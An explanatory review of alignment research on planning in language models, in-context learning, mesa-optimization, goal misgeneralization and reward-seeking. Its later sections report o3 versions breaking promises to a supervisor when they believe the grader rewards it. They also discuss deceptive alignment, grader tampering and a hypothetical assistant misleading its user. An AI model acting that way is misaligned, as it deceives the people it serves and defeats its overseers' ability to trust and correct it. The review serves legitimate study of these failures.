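Jenner and colleagues found evidence in 2024 that a chess network had learned to look ahead, which fits what Hubinger and colleagues expected of chess. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui cite this result as a reason to look for planning in language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a good choice of token can depend on a word that comes later.

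Finding a word in a model's internal activity before the model writes it does not prove that the model is planning. If a model always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the task needs no plan. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) therefore set two causal conditions for planning. First, the model must have an internal representation of a word, and this representation must cause the model to write that word later (*forward planning*). Second, the same representation must cause the model to write a context that suits the word (*backward planning*).

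Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an" because "accountant" follows it. The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was correct. In that model, features that represented "accountant" were active before the article and made "an" more likely. Switching them off made the model worse at choosing "an". Amplifying the equivalent features in mid-sized models corrected many of their mistakes. The largest model also planned when it had to choose between "is" and "are" before a number it first had to calculate.

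Hanna and Ameisen found little of the longer-range planning that rhyming couplets require. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. It usually wrote most of the second line without preparing for the rhyme, then retrieved the rhyme sound from the earlier text near the end. When the researchers steered the model toward a different rhyme, it often switched to the new sound, which met the condition for forward planning. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did.

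Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku met both conditions in earlier work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues. After a line that ended with "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" before it wrote the second line. When the researchers changed this representation, both the second line's final word and the words leading up to it changed.

Ma and Rui studied where language models store the upcoming rhyme when they write a couplet, using three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the rhyme at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63% of completions to the other rhyme. It had almost no effect in the other models, which kept drawing the rhyme from the last word of the first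 line. Those models included Llama-3.1-70B, so size alone does not explain the difference. The test used only five pairs of prompts, and it examined only where the rhyme comes from, not whether Gemma prepares the rest of the line for it.

These results show that a language model can represent a word as a target and work toward it, but not that it generates several continuations internally and scores them, as the 2019 definition would require. Stronger models may do more than these results show, since planning increased with size within the Qwen-3 family. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training on text does little to encourage planning, because the text supplies the correct next word even when the model has prepared badly for it. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output may encourage planning, because the model has to continue from its earlier choices.

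### Learning from a prompt as optimization

Language models might also be optimizers in another sense. If a prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, a model can often do the next one without any change to its parameters, an ability called in-context learning. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) offered one explanation in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They showed that a single layer of a simplified transformer, the kind of network behind language models, can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its input.

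Suppose the examples pair the input 1 with the output 2, and the input 2 with the output 4. The next input is 3. A simple learner could assume that the output is some weight w times the input, start from w = 0 and take one step of size 0.2 to reduce its squared error:

```
error:         L(w) = ½ [ (1·w − 2)² + (2·w − 4)² ]
slope at w=0:  1·(0 − 2) + 2·(0 − 4)  =  −10
new weight:    0 − 0.2 × (−10)  =  2
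prediction:    2 × 3  =  6
```

An attention layer can reach the same answer without storing the new weight anywhere. Attention compares the current input with each example and combines information from the examples according to how well they match. In the simplified version, called linear attention, the match is just the product of the two inputs. The new input 3 therefore has a match of 3 with the first example and 6 with the second. Multiplying each match by that example's output and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. The layer's parameters supply the factor of 0.2, which makes the prediction 6. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the examples, so their version would need a step size of 0.4 here.)

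They also trained such layers on many regression problems, and training produced essentially this solution. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that this solution is the best available for one layer of linear attention and data of this kind. Von Oswald and colleagues described the trained transformers as mesa-optimizers, though they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

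Ordinary language models may learn from prompts in some other way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the earlier experiments trained networks on sequences of regression examples, whereas language models train on natural text. The construction also needs matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and those in the language model LLaMA-7B are far less sparse. Finally, reordering the examples in a prompt changes a language model's answers, but a gradient step that uses all the examples at once gives the same result in any order. This doesn't rule out methods that process examples one by one. Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA-7B's in-context learning with actual gradient descent and found that the two changed its output in different ways. They regard the equivalence of in-context learning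 and gradient descent as an open hypothesis. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extended the idea from regression to classification, proposing that transformers may learn to classify by a variant called kernel gradient descent.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not imply that a language model has a goal in the world. Von Oswald and others argued again in 2023 that transformers mesa-optimize a regression loss, and Taufeeque and colleagues object that this is not agentic behavior. The 2019 paper counts gradient descent as an optimizer, so the label "mesa-optimizer" is defensible. But the layer improves how well a weight fits a few examples, and stops once it has produced a prediction. It does not choose among actions or predict their consequences. Such a layer can fit the wrong pattern and predict badly, but it has no lasting objective to protect by behaving well during training.

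## Goal misgeneralization: the problem defined by behavior

Although researchers have mapped the Sokoban planner in detail, it counts as a mesa-optimizer only on a generous reading of the definition. Developers may not need to settle whether a system is a mesa-optimizer to find out whether it will pursue the wrong goal. They can train it on correct feedback, change its situation and watch what it does. If it competently pursues a goal nobody intended, this is *goal misgeneralization*.

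### Dividing the problem by objectives or by generalization

Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) revises the vocabulary while keeping objectives at the center. It divides alignment into having acceptable aims and *capability robustness*, the ability to carry out those aims in new situations. Acceptable aims require both outer alignment and *objective robustness*, which means that the objective a system appears to pursue stays acceptable by the standard of the base objective. Inner alignment is one way to achieve objective robustness, but it applies only to mesa-optimizers, so a system that runs no search cannot be inner misaligned even if it lacks objective robustness.

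In *Objective Robustness and Inner Alignment Terminology* (2021), Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco see a difficulty in relying on the behavioral objective. If an observer infers this objective by treating everything the system does as intended, the objective only restates the behavior, and the system can never fail at it. If the observer allows for mistakes, someone has to decide which actions are mistakes and which reflect strange preferences.

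Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, suggested a way to divide the alignment problem that, unlike Hubinger's, doesn't require the system to have an inner objective. Its two parts are getting the behavior developers want in training and making sure that the system never behaves catastrophically on any other input.

Suppose a game-playing agent has always found a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent still dodges every obstacle and runs to the right-hand end. In Hubinger's scheme, this agent lacks objective robustness, but it is inner misaligned only if it contains a mesa-objective. In Shah's scheme, its behavior was good in training and generalized badly, and Koch and Langosco say one could call this inner misalignment in a broad sense. They admit that the line between a wrong goal and a missing skill is blurry, since one could also say the agent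 never learned to pursue coins. They find it more natural to say that it learned to get through levels but learned the wrong reason to do it.

Shah's division is easier to apply because developers can observe behavior, but it gives them less warning. A deceptive system and an honest one look the same until they face a situation where they behave differently, and by then the deceptive one may have done harm.

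### Agents that keep their skills and pursue the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Its definition compares two explanations of a system's behavior in a new environment. The system may be an *agent*, which acts as if pursuing a reward, or a *device*, which follows a fixed rule. Each explanation covers many possible rewards or rules, weighted by how plausible they are before the system's behavior is observed. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns little of the intended reward and its actions are more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

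In a small grid world, the researchers could compute both probabilities. They calculated a 0.9999 probability of being an agent for a system that walked to where its goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that got stuck. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so for video games they proposed a goal that would explain the behavior.

One of the games was CoinRun, in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end. The coin still slightly influenced the agent, since the agent missed it less often than it would have missed an invisible one. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior.

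Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Nothing in training had indicated whether color or shape mattered, so the gem is the wrong choice only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines.

The researchers also looked at the CoinRun agent's own estimate of the reward it could expect, which the training method uses to improve the policy that chooses actions. The estimate was highest when the agent stood against the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. The researchers then made the wall passable. An agent guided by its estimate would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but this one ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. As with the Sokoban planner,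 inferring the agent's goal from its internal values would have led to a wrong prediction.

Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. A well-tuned set of reflexes for running and jumping might produce the same results in CoinRun.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and added the condition that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. Without this condition, some cases of incompetence would count as goal misgeneralization. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

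Their main example is an agent that had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow. The researchers then paired it with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following and losing points, although it could observe its past rewards. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers turned the trained agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This is an ordinary loss of competence and does much less damage.

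That agent's failure was unplanned, but Shah and colleagues designed another case deliberately. In a grid world, an agent gains points by collecting apples and loses points when monsters catch it. Shields protect the agent but earn no points. One agent was trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, so it did well by concentrating on shields. In episodes of 200 steps, the monsters were often gone before the end, but the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

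The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. The language model Gopher received ten examples of how to evaluate expressions such as "x + y − 3" by asking the user for the unknown values. Each example had two unknowns. Given "6 + 2", the model asked what 6 was before it answered.

InstructGPT, an early chatbot trained on human ratings, is a harder case. It gave detailed advice on shoplifting, perhaps because its training had mostly rewarded informative answers to innocent questions. But its raters were told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback itself was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. They also say their designed examples give little information about how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice.

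### More varied training as a remedy

Longer training episodes stopped the agent from hoarding shields. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps encountered situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained on episodes of 200 steps. As in CoinRun, more varied training helped because it included situations in which the wrong goal earned less reward.

Developers can use this remedy only if they know which situations to include. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a major war. They imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before COVID-19, that learned to book restaurants because its user liked meeting friends there. During the pandemic, it keeps booking restaurants and misleads her about the risk of infection, even though it knows she prefers video calls.

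Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, let an adversary look for the revealing situations. It selects levels in which the agent has high *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets:

```
regret of π in a level  =  best possible reward  −  reward of π
ordinary training:   maximize the average reward of π over a fixed mix of levels
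minimax regret:      minimize the regret of π on the worst mix of levels
```

Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the corner of the maze in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages about 0.99 points. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce this mouse. An adversary would choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, where the mouse's regret is 1, and training would have to continue.

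Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can end with a policy that pursues the wrong goal whenever the share of revealing levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates. They also prove that under minimax regret, a policy within some margin of the optimum stays within that margin of the best possible reward however the mix of levels changes. This is because a policy that can observe which level it is in could in principle be optimal in all of them, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most 0.01 on any mix.

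The proof assumes an ideal adversary and nearly ideal training, so the researchers also tested real methods in three grid worlds. Ordinary training needed revealing levels to make up about 10% of the total in two of them and 1% in the third, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold. The best regret-based method worked at every nonzero proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000. But it calculated the best possible reward exactly, which is rarely feasible outside small mazes. When it had to estimate that reward from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex of the three grid worlds.

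The adversary also needs revealing levels to select, so either the training levels must include some or the adversary must be able to create them by editing. And the reward must be correct in the unusual situations the adversary finds, which are the ones designers are least likely to have considered.

### Whether a model should adopt the reward as its goal

All this work treats the training reward as the goal a system should have learned. Alex Turner objects to that in two 2022 essays, *Reward is not the optimization target* and *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. According to a 2023 summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the second essay concerns a strategy in which developers express what they want very precisely in a loss function, train an AI on it and get the AI to care only about optimizing it. Turner argues that every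 step adds a serious difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

His reason is that reward changes a system without necessarily becoming what the system wants. Suppose people reward a robot each time it puts litter in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, such as noticing litter and reaching for it. The robot may end up caring about litter without ever thinking about reward. Developers could therefore use an imperfect reward to produce good values, much as parents can raise an honest child whose chief aim isn't praise. Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into *shard theory*, which describes a trained agent's values as many separate influences on its decisions, each strengthened by past reward and active in certain contexts.

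Turner is right that a model can be good without sharing its reward's objective. But developers still have to predict which values a given reward will produce. The CoinRun reward strengthened running to the right, and nobody could have been sure of that from the reward and the training levels alone. On Turner's account, the difficulty is predicting how training generalizes rather than matching two objectives, which is close to Shah's division. Reward can also still become the goal on his account, because if a model sometimes reasons about how to get a high score, and the reasoning works, reward will strengthen that too.

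### Models that aim at the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this happens. A model is *reward-seeking*, in the paper's terms, to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves like an obedient one. To tell the two apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

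The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Later versions also tended to side more with the grader on neutral coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the documents described conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run.

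*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. So Turner is right that training on reward does not automatically make reward the goal. But the late o3 version shows that reward can come to guide a model's choices, even when the model believes its developers want something else.

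*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how such a tendency could spread, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait is associated with success. In a small simulation, traits that accompanied high reward became more common even though the reward function did not include them. A trait that never appears cannot accompany reward, so on this account training can strengthen a model's habit of thinking about its grader only if the model already does so occasionally.

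Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a related framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favors reward-seeking in particular, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes it more likely to emerge. Suppose training consists of 1,000 rounds. If the rounds are split equally among 10 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind can be reinforced in 100 rounds. If they are split equally among 500 kinds, the habit can be reinforced in only two. Working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000 rounds in both cases. The o3 results do not test this hypothesis because they compare earlier and later stages of one run, rather than varied training with narrow training.

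More varied training helps when pursuing the unwanted goal lowers reward in some of the added situations. It helped in CoinRun because running to the right earns nothing when the coin is elsewhere, so a few such levels discourage it. But as Højmark and colleagues note, a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward scores well in every environment, so training cannot penalize it. The adversary in minimax regret would not help either, since a model that always earns the highest possible reward has zero regret.

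Whether a reward-seeking model is inner aligned depends on why it seeks reward. If it is a mesa-optimizer whose objective is the training score itself, it is inner aligned by the 2019 definition. If it then lies because the grader rewards lying, the fault is in outer alignment. If it seeks reward only to avoid modification, it is deceptively aligned, which is a failure of inner alignment. The measurements on o3 do not distinguish these cases. The rule the programmers wrote is also distinct from the number the grader reports. A model that aims at the number might tamper with the grader, so its objective matches the base objective only while it has no opportunity to tamper.

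In Shah's scheme, the answer depends on the feedback. It is goal misgeneralization if the grader rewarded honesty throughout training and the model later lies because it thinks some new grader prefers that. Either way, a perfect match with the reward would not make the model trustworthy, because it would be honest only while it believed a grader rewarded honesty. On this point the evidence favors Turner, who thinks developers should not aim for such a match.

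Hubinger has continued to treat inner alignment as a serious problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, he judged most current language models to be fairly well aligned but was very worried about their successors. He expected models smarter than their overseers to be harder to oversee, and he feared that reinforcement learning on long tasks would favor models that seek power. The o3 results, which came out eight months later, do not contradict his judgment of the models that companies had released, because they concern a training run without safety training.
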